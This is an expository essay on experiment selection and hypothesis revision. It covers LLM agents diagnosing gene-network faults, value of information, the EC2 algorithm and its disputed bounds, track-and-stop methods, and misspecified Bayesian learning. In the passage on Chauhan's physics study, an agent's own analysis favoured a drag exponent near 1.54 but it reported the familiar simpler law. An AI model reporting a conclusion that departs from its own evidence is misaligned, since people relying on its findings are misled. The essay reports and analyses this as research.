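An agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it in both directions, by blocking it and boosting it. The correct suspicion may therefore explain both the extra test and the correct diagnosis, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge, so the link between the two doesn't establish that agents should test everything in both directions. One of their comparison programs also counts against that recommendation. It blocks and boosts every gene and has the general form of the equations that govern the organism, yet it scored only 10% on diagnosis. To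 find out whether the second direction helps, researchers would have to assign some agents to use it and compare their diagnoses with those of other agents.

### Predicting what each fault would do

To locate the failure, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models evidence in easier forms. They first showed a single experiment with two possible faults, the result each fault predicted, and the actual result. Six of the seven models almost always chose the right fault when the result was decisive, and they also dropped a working hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. (DeepSeek V3 sometimes abandoned a hypothesis that the result supported.)

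All seven did worse when the two faults predicted nearly the same result. The right answer was that the experiment did not show which fault was present, but they gave it only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result, treating noise as evidence.

For each of the 43 organisms, the models then read the complete record of experiments from an earlier session. Opus 4.6 had run almost all of these sessions. Some questions listed two possible faults and gave the predicted result of every experiment under each fault. Others listed the two faults without the predictions, and in the rest the model had to name the fault without being given any candidates.

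| Model | Two faults, predictions given | Two faults, no predictions | No candidates given | Model's own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

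When the predictions were available, the models could find the decisive experiment in a long record. Without them, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The same drop appeared with records from Qwen 3.5's sessions. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to work out what result an experiment would give under each possible fault. An agent needs to know this to learn from the result or to recognize in advance that a test would separate the faults.

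Qwen 3.5's scores don't fit this explanation neatly. It did little better than chance when choosing between two faults, yet when it was given no candidates, it named the right fault out of more than 40 possibilities 77% of the time. It may have found the fault without comparing predictions. Each score is based on 43 questions, so it is uncertain by roughly 13 percentage points in either direction.

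GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 failed partly because they gathered poor evidence, not only because they failed to use the evidence they had. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms from its own experiments but 37% from the records it was given (last column of the table), and GPT-5.1 improved from 12% to 42%. Opus 4.6, which had produced nearly all the records, did no better when it reread them.

It is also hard to decide what counts as unused evidence, because Gogleva and colleagues identified the separating tests from the true connections between genes, which the agents didn't know. Blocking a gene might lower a trait under one fault and leave it unchanged under another, but if the connections were different, the same result might point the other way. An agent that is unsure about both the fault and the connections may need several more experiments before it can interpret the result. None of the comparison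 programs shows how well an ideal reasoner would do with 31 experiments and no more knowledge than the agents had, so some of the evidence that seems wasted may have been impossible for anyone to use.

In a large audit of AI systems for science, cited by Gogleva and colleagues, Ríos-García and others found that the systems ignored evidence in most of the sessions examined and rarely revised a hypothesis after a refutation.

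In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, another unreviewed preprint, Chauhan (2026) has an agent built on Claude Code analyze data from simulated worlds with altered laws of physics, such as one where gravity weakens slightly faster with distance than Newton's law says. In the 20 graded trials with altered laws, the agent's proposed law predicted new data well enough to pass in 8 and had the right form in 5. The study is unfinished, with only 22 of 60 planned trials graded and two of those using ordinary physics, so the results can't show whether familiar laws misled the agent.

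The trials on drag, the force that slows a moving object, resemble the bee game. The true force grew with speed raised to the power 1.6, while the familiar law uses a power of 1. In one trial the agent's own analysis favored a power of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar law because it was simpler. That law passed the tests on new data, as did the agent's laws in the other four drag trials, although only one of the five had the right form. The tests didn't distinguish the true law from the simpler one well enough to expose the mistake.

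### Evidence never gathered and evidence never used

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Full feedback fixes the problem for most beekeepers, because they can use the missing evidence once they have it. More experiments made little difference to the language models' accuracy, but a list of each hypothesis's predictions raised it to 88% or more.

But the difference between people and models is easy to exaggerate. In *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”* (Bordalo, 2025), a set of conference slides about Rich and Gureckis's work, Bordalo points out that people also hold on to false beliefs when the evidence is freely available. In an experiment he describes, by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, people estimated whether a patient had a disease, knowing that the disease was rare and the test accurate. After each estimate they learned whether the patient was ill, but for up to 200 rounds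 they kept giving too little weight to the disease's rarity. People who received no statistics at the start formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the outcomes.

Bordalo suggests that people first decide what kind of problem they face, and that this determines which facts they attend to. His explanation doesn't require a preference for simple rules, since people can also mistake a simple problem for a more complicated one. It also explains why more information might not help, which Rich and Gureckis's account of missing feedback does not. Their account still fits the bee game better, because full feedback made a large difference there. But 28% of Liu and colleagues' players failed to learn the full rule even with full feedback and a random order, so missing evidence wasn't their only problem.

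Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast between the beekeepers and the models. A beekeeper loses 3 points for approaching the wrong bee, which is a reason to stop exploring. In the gene task, a bad result only uses up one of the agent's allotted experiments, and choosing experiments at random would usually turn up one that separates the hypotheses. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same task, with the same penalty for an experiment that goes badly.

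## Choosing tests when the rival hypotheses are known

Gogleva and colleagues' language models could pick the right fault from a long record once they had a list of the observations to expect from each fault. An agent with such a list can also judge an experiment before running it, because it can work out how likely each outcome is and what it would believe and do afterward. Murjani and Patel's search procedure shows whether any available test separates two hypotheses. When several tests do, the agent has to choose among them, and the test that reduces its uncertainty most may not help it decide what to do.

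### Value of information and information gain

The *value of information* of a test is the expected payoff from choosing after the test, minus the expected payoff from choosing now:

VoI = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₕ P(h | x) u(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h)

Here x runs over the possible outcomes, a over the actions and h over the hypotheses, and u(a, h) is the payoff of action a if h is true. *Information gain* leaves payoffs out. It is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

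IG = H(before) − Σₓ P(x) H(after x), where H = −Σₕ P(h) log₂ P(h)

Suppose a patient has one of three infections. Infections h1 and h2 each have probability 0.45, and drug A cures both. Infection h3 has probability 0.10, and only drug B cures it. Test 1 shows whether the patient has h2, and test 2 shows whether she has h3.

| | Test 1 (detects h2) | Test 2 (detects h3) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.99 bits | 0.47 bits |
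| Chance of choosing the right drug afterward | 90% | 100% |
| Value of information, in right choices per hundred | 0 | 10 |

Without a test, the doctor gives A and is right 90% of the time. If test 1 detects h2, she gives A. If it doesn't, h1 is more than four times as likely as h3, so she still gives A. Test 1 provides twice as much information as test 2 but never changes the prescription.

The ranking depends on the payoffs. Suppose giving A to a patient with h3 does twenty times as much harm as giving B to a patient who needs A. A doctor who can't test then gives everyone B. Test 1 now lets her give A to the 45% of patients who have h2, which halves the expected harm, although the test's information gain is still 0.99 bits.

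When the harms are equal, an agent can still score tests in bits if it measures information about the right drug instead of the infection. Test 1 then provides 0.09 bits and test 2 provides 0.47, so the agent chooses test 2, which is the better test. But both this measure and the value of information can mislead an agent that evaluates tests one at a time.

### Two gene tests and a hundred antibody tests

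Tests that are worthless individually, like the earlier symptom questions, cause more trouble when the agent may choose tests with a small immediate value instead.

Suppose a patient needs drug A if two genes are both active or both inactive, and drug B otherwise. Each gene is active in half of patients, independently of the other. There are also tests for a hundred antibodies. Each patient reacts to exactly one antibody, all equally likely, and the reaction shows which drug she needs. All the tests cost the same.

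Testing one gene leaves the doctor's chance of choosing the right drug at 50%, while the first antibody test raises it to 50.5%. A doctor who always runs the test with the highest immediate value therefore never tests a gene. She tests antibodies one by one and needs about 50 tests on average, although the two gene tests would have identified the right drug. She makes the same mistake if she ranks tests by how much each one reduces her uncertainty about the right drug.

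Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, prove that such losses have no fixed limit. With n equally likely hypotheses, both ways of ranking tests can require on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan. They also show how ranking tests by their information about the hypotheses can lead an agent to run unnecessary tests. Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely infections, each with its own test, and 99 of the infections respond to treatment A while one responds to treatment B. Every test is equally informative about which infection the patient has, so an agent might run about 50 of them before it stops. Testing for the one infection that needs B would have been enough to choose the treatment.

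An agent could avoid these mistakes by comparing whole testing plans, but that soon takes too much computation. Golovin and colleagues therefore looked for a score that an agent can apply to one test at a time without making such bad mistakes.

### Cutting edges between hypotheses

Their algorithm is called EC2, short for equivalence class edge cutting. It gives a test credit for ruling out possible confusions between hypotheses that need different actions, even if the test doesn't yet change the choice. It works as follows:

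1. Group the hypotheses by their best action.
2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different groups, and give it a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. For each possible outcome of a test, find the hypotheses that the outcome would rule out. Add up the weights of all edges with at least one end at such a hypothesis. The outcome "cuts" these edges.
4. Average this total over the outcomes and divide by the cost of the test.
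5. Run the test with the highest score, remove the edges it cuts, and repeat until no edges remain.

With the three infections, h1 and h2 both need A, so there is no edge between them. The edges from h1 to h3 and from h2 to h3 each weigh 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045. If test 1 detects h2, it rules out h1 and h3 and cuts both edges. If it doesn't, it rules out only h2 and cuts one edge. The expected weight cut is

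0.45 × 0.09 + 0.55 × 0.045 ≈ 0.065

Test 2 cuts both edges whatever the result, because it rules out either h3 or every other hypothesis. Its expected cut is 0.09. If the tests cost the same, EC2 runs test 2 and stops, without determining whether a patient who needs A has h1 or h2.

EC2 also handles the gene tests well. The edges have a total weight of 0.25. Testing the first gene halves the hypotheses in both groups, which cuts edges with a total weight of 0.1875, while the first antibody test cuts only about 0.007 on average. The second gene test then cuts all the remaining edges, so EC2 finishes in two tests.

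This score is suitable for choosing tests one at a time because a test's expected cut never increases as the agent learns more, a property Golovin and colleagues call *adaptive submodularity*. The value of information lacks this property, as the gene tests show.

### How good EC2 is guaranteed to be

Golovin and colleagues stated that EC2's expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times that of the best possible plan, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For the three infections, this factor is 5.6. No efficient algorithm is likely to do much better in general, because it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

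Their bound relies on a general theorem about greedy algorithms, and *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (2017) disputed the proof. In *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) proved a weaker version, with a factor at most four times the original. It limits the cost to 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times the minimum, where for EC2 Q is the total weight of the edges and η is the smallest weight. For the three infections, Q is 0.09 and η is 0.045, which gives a factor of 6.8. EC2 finds the best plan in this case, so the guarantee is loose.

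The original theorem was false as well as unproved. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample with four hidden switches, each on with a probability of about 28%. An agent wants to see one positive result. Test a is positive if switch 1 or 2 is on, test b if switch 3 or 4 is on, and test c if switch 1 or 3 is on. These tests cost 1 each, and a fourth test costs 3.6 and is always positive. The best plan is to run a, then b, then the fourth test, stopping at the first positive result, for an average cost of 2.50. A greedy agent may start with c, which is as likely to be positive as a or b but shares a switch with each, and this raises the average cost to 2.88.

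The theorem implies that greedy choice should be optimal in this case. Harris and Nagarajan raised the ratio to 1.3 with a larger example. This doesn't show that EC2 itself can exceed its original bound, because seeing a positive result is a different goal from cutting edges. But the repaired bound is safer to rely on.

Both bounds require a finite list of hypotheses, known prior probabilities and known test costs. Each hypothesis must also determine the outcome of every test, so repeating a test gives no new information. Together, the tests must distinguish any two hypotheses that call for different actions.

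If tests can err, the agent can treat each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis. For example, if exactly one of ten tests gives a wrong result and nobody knows which, each infection becomes ten hypotheses. EC2 then groups these by the action that would look best after all ten tests. Its guarantee covers how much testing it takes to reach the choice the agent would make after running every test, and that choice may still be wrong. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that if the goal is to find the true cause, noise can leave some edges uncut even after every test.

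The number of error patterns can also grow exponentially, so Golovin and colleagues designed a faster approximation of EC2. They tested it by having it choose questions to reveal which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. In 1,000 simulated cases with noisy answers, the approximation identified the right theory more accurately than information gain, which did better than random questions. Value of information did significantly worse than random questions, probably because a single noisy answer rarely changes which theory seems most likely. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

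Another limitation of EC2 is that it keeps testing until it is certain which action is best, regardless of how much a mistake would matter. In the infection example, if giving test 2 to a hundred patients were worse than ten wrong prescriptions, the doctor should skip it and give everyone A. Calculating the value of information would show this, so an agent could use EC2 to choose the order of its tests and the value of the whole plan to decide whether to test at all.

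### Hypotheses with several acceptable actions

EC2 assigns each hypothesis a single best action, but often several actions would work. Suppose drugs A and B each cure infection h1, B and C each cure h2, and A and C each cure h3. Any two of these infections share a drug, so no edge would connect them. But no drug cures all three, so a doctor who relied on edges would stop testing too soon.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, solve this by linking hypotheses in larger groups. Their algorithm, hyperedge cutting, forms every group of k hypotheses that share no acceptable action, and weights each group by the product of its members' probabilities. A group may include the same hypothesis more than once. The algorithm then chooses tests as EC2 does, and a group is cut when an outcome rules out any of its members. The size k never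 needs to exceed the largest number of acceptable actions for any hypothesis, plus one.

In the example, k is 3 and the only such group contains all three infections, so any test that rules out one of them is enough. If it rules out h3, the doctor gives B without knowing whether the patient has h1 or h2. Javdani and colleagues prove that the agent has identified the action exactly when it has cut all the groups.

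They applied the method to a robot that has to find a button by touch and push it. The robot only needs to locate the button precisely enough for one of its possible pushes to succeed. They state that the method needs at most k ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the minimum amount of testing, but their proof uses the same faulty theorem as EC2's. Applying Al-Thani and colleagues' result multiplies the bound by four. Larger groups also take more computation, since the number of possible groups grows exponentially with k.

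### The cheapest mix of repeated tests

A doctor can learn more by treating another patient with the same drug, because outcomes vary between patients. When tests can be repeated like this, the agent has to decide how many times to run each one. The statistician Herman Chernoff studied this kind of problem in 1959, and Huang states it in terms of costs, using methods based on Chernoff's work.

It is easiest to begin by supposing that we know which hypothesis is true and want the cheapest evidence that would convince someone who doesn't. The *KL divergence* measures how much evidence one run of a test provides on average. If the outcome x has probability P(x) under the true hypothesis and Q(x) under a rival, the divergence is

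d = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

If a drug cures 60% of patients and the rival hypothesis is that it cures 30%, d is 0.6 ln 2 + 0.4 ln(4/7), or about 0.19. A hundred patients then add about 19 to the log odds, in line with the example at the start.

To bring the chance of error down to ε, the agent needs log odds of about ln(1/ε) against each rival. For an error of 1%, this is 4.6, which takes about 24 patients in the drug example. But the agent can ignore rivals that share the true hypothesis's best action. If test t costs cₜ and provides evidence dₜ(j) against rival j, the cheapest numbers of runs nₜ solve this problem:

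minimize Σₜ cₜ nₜ, subject to Σₜ nₜ dₜ(j) ≥ ln(1/ε) for every rival j that calls for a different action

It is convenient to replace ln(1/ε) with 1, solve the problem, and multiply the answer by ln(1/ε) afterward. Suppose test a costs 1 and provides 0.1 against rival 1 but nothing against rival 2. Test b costs 3 and provides 0.1 against rival 1 and 0.2 against rival 2. The conditions are then

0.1nₐ + 0.1n_b ≥ 1 and 0.2n_b ≥ 1

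Only b provides evidence against rival 2, so the agent needs at least five runs of b. These also provide half of the evidence it needs against rival 1. It can get the other half from five more runs of b, at a cost of 15, or from five runs of a, at a cost of 5. The best mix is therefore five runs of each test, for a total cost of 20. For a 1% error, the agent needs about 23 runs of each, for a total cost of 92.

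If rival 1 calls for the same action as the true hypothesis, the first condition no longer applies. Five runs of b are then enough, and the cost falls from 20 to 15. An agent that tried to identify the true hypothesis would spend a third more than one that tried to identify only the right action.

Huang proves that no procedure can do much better than this calculation suggests. Any procedure that keeps its error rate at or below ε under every hypothesis has an average cost of at least C(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε), where C is the cost from the simplified problem. With C = 20 and an error rate of 1%, the minimum is about 90. Huang applies the result to aliasing, but the calculation depends only on which hypotheses share an answer. If some rival needs a different action and no test provides evidence against it, the simplified problem has no solution, and the agent needs something other than a better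 mix of tests.

### Finding the mix while testing

An agent that knew the true hypothesis would have no need to test, so it can't look up the best mix in advance. To see how much the mix can vary, suppose the tests above have positive or negative results with these probabilities. Test a is positive half the time under both the original hypothesis H0 and rival 2, and 28.7% of the time under rival 1. Test b is positive 50% of the time under H0, 28.7% under rival 1 and 21.3% under rival 2. These figures reproduce the divergences above when H0 is true. If all three hypotheses call for different actions, the best mixes are:

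| True hypothesis | Runs of a | Runs of b | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Rival 1 | 10.7 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Rival 2 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 26.3 |

Each figure must be multiplied by ln(1/ε). If rival 1 is true, test a separates it from both alternatives, so running the more expensive test b is wasteful. If rival 2 is true, the agent needs b to rule out H0 and many runs of a to rule out rival 1.

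*Track-and-stop* methods, which Garivier and Kaufmann developed in 2016, estimate the best mix of tests while the agent gathers evidence. The agent finds the hypothesis that best fits the record so far and calculates which mix would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then runs the test that is furthest behind its share of that mix and updates its estimate. It also runs every test occasionally, so that it keeps collecting the evidence it would need to correct a wrong early guess. It stops when the evidence against every rival hypothesis that calls for a different action passes a threshold.

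Huang shows that a version of this method has an expected cost of C ln(1/ε) plus a remainder that grows more slowly than ln(1/ε). The proof assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, that every outcome is possible under every hypothesis, and that for each pair of hypotheses some test separates them. As the permitted error ε shrinks, learning the mix accounts for a smaller share of the total cost.

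At ordinary error rates, though, the extra cost can be large. Suppose rival 1 is true, but the agent starts out believing H0 and runs b ten times. The ten runs cost 30 and save fewer than two runs of a. The total cost rises by 58%, from about 49 to 78, for a 1% error, and by 19% for an error of one in a million.

Huang identifies a case in which the extra cost never becomes negligible. Two hypotheses may have the same best action and predict the same outcomes for every test, but differ on the tests' costs. Suppose tests a and b are equally informative, and a costs 1 and b costs 3 under one hypothesis, with the costs reversed under the other. If the agent can't observe the costs, it can't tell which test is cheaper. Splitting its runs evenly costs an average of 2 per run under either hypothesis, twice as much as using only the cheaper test. Huang constructs a case in which the cost also doubles.

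An agent that keeps acting indefinitely gives up reward to run its tests. Graves and Lai (1997) derived a lower bound on this lost reward, called regret, and *Optimal Learning for Structured Bandits* (Van Parys and Golrezaei, 2020) uses the bound to design an algorithm. The bound resembles the calculation above, with regret in place of the cost of a test and the logarithm of the number of rounds in place of ln(1/ε). Taking the best action causes no regret, so the agent needs to incur regret only for evidence that this action doesn't provide.

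Standard bandit algorithms, such as Thompson sampling, can do poorly by this measure. Van Parys and Golrezaei explain that these algorithms stop taking an action once they have confirmed that it isn't the best one, even if it would reveal a lot about the others. In the earlier pricing example, if the seller charged 8.50, 29% of customers would buy in the flat world and 1% in the steep world, so a single sale would multiply her odds on the flat world by 29. A sale at 6.67 would multiply them by only 1.5. But 8.50 isn't the best price in either world, so an algorithm that tries only prices that might be best would never charge it.

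The calculation can also be hard when there are infinitely many rival hypotheses. An earlier method solved the full problem in every round. Van Parys and Golrezaei's algorithm first checks whether it already has enough evidence, and if so, it takes the action that looks best. Otherwise, it solves a simpler equivalent problem. The number of rounds in which it has to do this grows logarithmically. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In simulations, it did about as well on average as algorithms designed for particular kinds of structure.

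### Running an experiment only if it could change a decision

These methods all assume that the agent knows how likely each outcome is under each hypothesis. An agent that is new to its environment seldom knows this. *EvoBelief*, an unreviewed preprint by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), describes a language-model agent that uses a simpler rule. The agent runs an experiment only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead it to take different next actions, it can set up the experiment, and it doesn't already know enough to answer the question.

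The agent stores its beliefs as rules of the form "under condition C, action A produces result Y". Each rival rule's prediction is fixed before an experiment, so one result can support some rules and contradict others. A result that every rival rule predicted supports none of them. In most of the environments, the agent can use a rule in its plans only after the rule has held in at least two separate episodes and with different objects.

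The rule for admitting experiments is a rough check that an experiment's value of information is above zero. It doesn't compare two useful experiments, since the agent runs them in the order their questions come up. It would also reject the first of the two gene tests if applied to one test at a time, because neither result would change the choice of drug. To avoid this, the agent would have to treat both tests as a single experiment.

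Wang and colleagues tested the agent in a grid world with two rooms, a locked door and three keys. The key that matches the door's color never works, and the working key changes without warning after 20 of the 40 episodes. Each of the two main versions also has a hidden complication. In one, the agent can lift the target box only after it has shut the door and emptied its hands. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model, the full agent succeeded in 79.17% of 240 episodes. Without experiments, it succeeded in only one episode (0.42%).

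This comparison overstates how well the agent would do elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used these series of episodes while developing the agent, and they designed the tasks to require a step the language model wouldn't predict. On new series, the agent succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for a matched agent that relied on the language model's existing beliefs. In an easier version without the hidden complication, the success rates were about 81% and 49%.

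Besides revealing information, experiments can bring the agent closer to its goal. An experiment with a key may leave the door open and the agent in the right room, with only a step or two remaining. One variant of the agent ran experiments and learned rules but never carried out a plan based on them. It still succeeded in 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full agent on the same series. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that ran experiments without checking whether the results could change a decision. Their findings therefore support experimenting in these environments, but can't show how much the check contributes.

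The results elsewhere were more mixed. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, the agent with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 71% of 90 tasks, compared with 53% for the matched agent. A rival system that learns from stored experience succeeded in 66%, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent also did well in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, but it ran no live experiments there, so its success is not evidence about how to choose them.

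Reactor Lab was the most direct test of separating rival hypotheses. The agent has to tune a reactor to a frequency that depends on some property of a crystal, such as its density or temperature, through an unknown formula. It proposes candidate formulas, runs experiments to eliminate them, and accepts a remaining formula only if it correctly predicts the frequency for an untested crystal. The agent completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while none of the three comparison agents completed any. In the standard tasks, 48 experiments eliminated 157 candidate formulas. A version that started with a formula from other tasks and ran no experiments completed none of the ten tasks it attempted.

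Noise caused most of the failures. In five of the 24 tasks, the relevant property was a radiation reading with random background, and the agent found no acceptable formula in any of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects call for statistical tests instead of just counting successes. In one of the harder tasks, the experiments ruled out every formula the agent proposed before its budget ran out.

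## Detecting a distinction that no current hypothesis contains

Wang and colleagues' agent could tell that its list of formulas was incomplete once it had ruled out every formula on it. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule usually gets no such warning, because the rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, and their probabilities always add up to 1. Even if they all fit the evidence badly, the one that fits best can end up with a probability close to 1.

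### Certainty in the closest wrong hypothesis

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none of the hypotheses is true, belief concentrates on those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, meaning those that each observation gives the least evidence against on average. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a preprint of a survey chapter, illustrates this with a fair coin and an agent who thinks the chance of heads is 25%, 30%, 60% or 90%. The divergence is 0.020 for 60% and 0.087 for 30%, the next closest. After a thousand tosses, the log odds for 60% against 30%, both of which are false, average about 67, or roughly 10²⁹ to 1.

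If the agent considers only 25% and 75%, which are equally far from the truth, its belief never settles. Each head multiplies the odds on 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. A surplus of ten heads or ten tails is common in a hundred tosses and gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 for the hypothesis it favors. The surplus keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent keeps swinging between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

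When the agent's actions determine what it observes, its behavior and belief can settle together into what Esponda and Pouzo call a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. The agent takes only actions that are best given its belief, and its belief includes only the hypotheses on its list that come closest to predicting the results of those actions. These predictions can still be wrong, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium they must be correct.

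A missing distinction can stay completely hidden in such an equilibrium. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a buyer offers a price for an item, and the owner accepts if the item is worth no more than that price to her. The buyer doesn't realize that owners of better items hold out for more. Suppose items are worth between 0 and 100 dollars to their owners, with every value equally likely. Each item is worth 30 dollars more to the buyer than to its owner. At a price of 20 dollars, the items he gets are worth 40 dollars to him on average. If he thinks this average would be the same at any price, 20 dollars is his best offer. But an offer of 30 dollars would bring him items worth 45 dollars on average and raise his expected gain per offer from 4 dollars to 4.50. Even if he tried 30 dollars for a while, he would only move his estimate of the average to somewhere between 40 and 45 dollars,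 because none of his hypotheses lets the average depend on the price.

In another of their examples, the misfit is easy to see. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and on average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high one. She should always charge 2, but every demand line she considers possible is too flat to pass through both points. If she always charges 2, the line that fits best predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, which would earn her more. If she always charges 10, the lines that fit best recommend 2. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 once in every 36 periods, expecting to sell 6.7 units and actually selling 2. She assumes that sales vary by about one unit through chance, so a shortfall of almost five should make her doubt all the lines she considers, but under Bayes' rule she only shifts probability among them, and they are all wrong.

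A patient agent can do worse than an impatient one. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies a seller who can charge a low, middle or high price. She considers two hypotheses, both false, one of which recommends the low price and the other the high price. At the high price, she expects a profit of 1 under one hypothesis and −3 under the other, measured from an arbitrary baseline. Her actual profit averages −1.3, which is closer to −3, so she moves toward the hypothesis that favors the low price. At the low price, her profits move her back toward the hypothesis that favors the high price. The middle price gives her no evidence for either hypothesis.

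An impatient seller has a 50% chance of ending up at the middle price. A sufficiently patient one keeps trying the extreme prices forever, because she thinks learning which hypothesis is true would be valuable. The middle price is the best of the three, with an average profit of −0.3, so the patient seller earns one unit less per period by experimenting. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a real seller might notice that she isn't converging and reconsider her model.

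To notice this, an agent has to compare its best hypothesis with the record instead of with the other hypotheses. Someone convinced that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should expect about 600 heads in a thousand tosses, give or take 15, and should doubt that belief after seeing 500. The same check would work for the seller who expected to sell 6.7 units. The buyer who always offers 20 dollars and the doctor whose two drugs both cure 60% of patients need a different kind of record, because their false beliefs perfectly fit the records they have.

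### Treating the same patient twice

Senn suggested treating the same patients repeatedly in the headache trial. In the two-drug example, suppose the illness returns and the doctor gives each patient drug A both times. In the uniform world, the chance of two cures is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the split world, it is 0.9² = 0.81 for type 1 and 0.3² = 0.09 for type 2, which averages 0.45.

| Result of giving A twice | Uniform world | Split world |
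|---|---|---|
| Two cures | 36% | 45% |
| One cure | 48% | 30% |
| No cures | 16% | 25% |

If the split world is true, each patient adds 0.071 on average to the log odds in its favor. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of about 3, so the doctor needs about 42 patients on average. But individual runs vary a lot. In about one run in ten, the evidence would still favor the uniform world after 42 patients, and the doctor would need about 145 patients to have a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

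She doesn't need to know any patient's type, or what types are. For any mixture of patients who keep their own cure rates,

P(two cures) = (average cure rate)² + variance of the cure rate across patients

The 0.09 excess over 0.36 is the square of 0.3, the distance of each type's cure rate from the average. The doctor can therefore measure how much patients differ before she has any idea what makes them different. Small differences are much harder to detect. If A cured 80% of one type and 40% of the other, she would need about 216 patients to reach the same average odds. If the rates were 65% and 55%, where testing for type is barely worth its burden, she would need about 55,000.

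An excess of double cures shows that patients differ, but not that they need different drugs. Some patients might simply be easier to cure. Suppose both drugs cure 90% of hardy patients and 30% of frail ones, and half of patients are hardy. Giving A twice then produces the same results as in the split world, although the choice of drug makes no difference to anyone. The doctor can separate the two possibilities by giving each patient A once and B once:

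| World | A cures both times | A and B both cure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36% | 36% |
| Split | 45% | 27% |
| Hardy and frail | 45% | 45% |

If the split world is true, about 40 patients who receive both drugs give average odds of 20 to 1 against the uniform world, and about 10 give the same odds against the hardy-and-frail world. Giving each patient A and then B is therefore the better experiment for someone choosing between drugs.

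These calculations assume that the result of the first treatment doesn't affect the result of the second. Suppose all patients are alike, but A works 75% of the time after it has cured a patient and 37.5% of the time after it has failed. Two courses of A then give exactly the same results as in the split world. A third course would help distinguish the two cases. If patients differ by type, the order of the results doesn't matter, so cure-cure-failure and cure-failure-cure each have a probability of 7.2%. If each result affects the next, the probabilities are 11.3% and 5.6%. The doctor also has to assume that a patient's type lasts from one treatment to the next, because she can't detect a type that changes at random between treatments. She can't use the method at all if the first treatment kills patients or cures them for good.

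After finding that patients differ, the doctor still has to work out how. Running different experiments on the same unit can help. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated world of 27 objects that differ in mass, size and electric charge, with three possible values for each. The agent is given only a number for each object. It can run six experiments, two for each property. For example, the results of hanging an object from a spring and of striking it both depend on its mass. In each round the agent picks an experiment, predicts the result and earns a reward if the prediction is right.

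After five million rounds, an agent could have memorized all 162 combinations of object and experiment. But an agent that has learned that the spring result always goes with the striking result can predict one from the other for an object it has rarely encountered. Ried and colleagues report that agents that had identified such hidden variables were noticeably better at applying what they knew to new experiences. Learning in their world is much easier than in a clinic, because the agent recognizes each returning object, every experiment depends on a single property, and the results never vary by chance.

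### When the past still helps to predict

Treating a patient twice is a special case of a more general test. If an agent's description of the present situation includes everything that matters for what happens next, knowing about earlier events can't improve its predictions. If it does improve them, something is missing from the description. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), an unreviewed preprint about programs that predict what a phone screen will show next, measures the improvement as

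G = H(next observation | present observation, action) − H(next observation | history, action)

where H is again entropy. In the split world, a doctor about to give a second course of A faces 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the result if she ignores the first course and 0.87 if she takes it into account. The difference of 0.10 bits is the same quantity as the 0.071 that each patient added to the log odds, in different units. In the uniform world it is zero.

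The test needs records that link each case to its own past. It measures how much the past adds to prediction, but it doesn't show which distinction is missing or whether that distinction matters to the choice of action. A doctor would also get a positive result in the hardy-and-frail world. Few long histories repeat exactly, so she would need a great deal of data to compare them.

In 1993 the computer scientist Andrew McCallum proposed a method for learning agents that keeps only some of these distinctions, called *utile distinction memory*. It works roughly as follows:

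1. Begin with one internal state for each observation.
2. Within each state, record the later reward that follows each action, and keep separate averages according to what came just before.
3. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, split the state.
4. Estimate the new model from the record and repeat.

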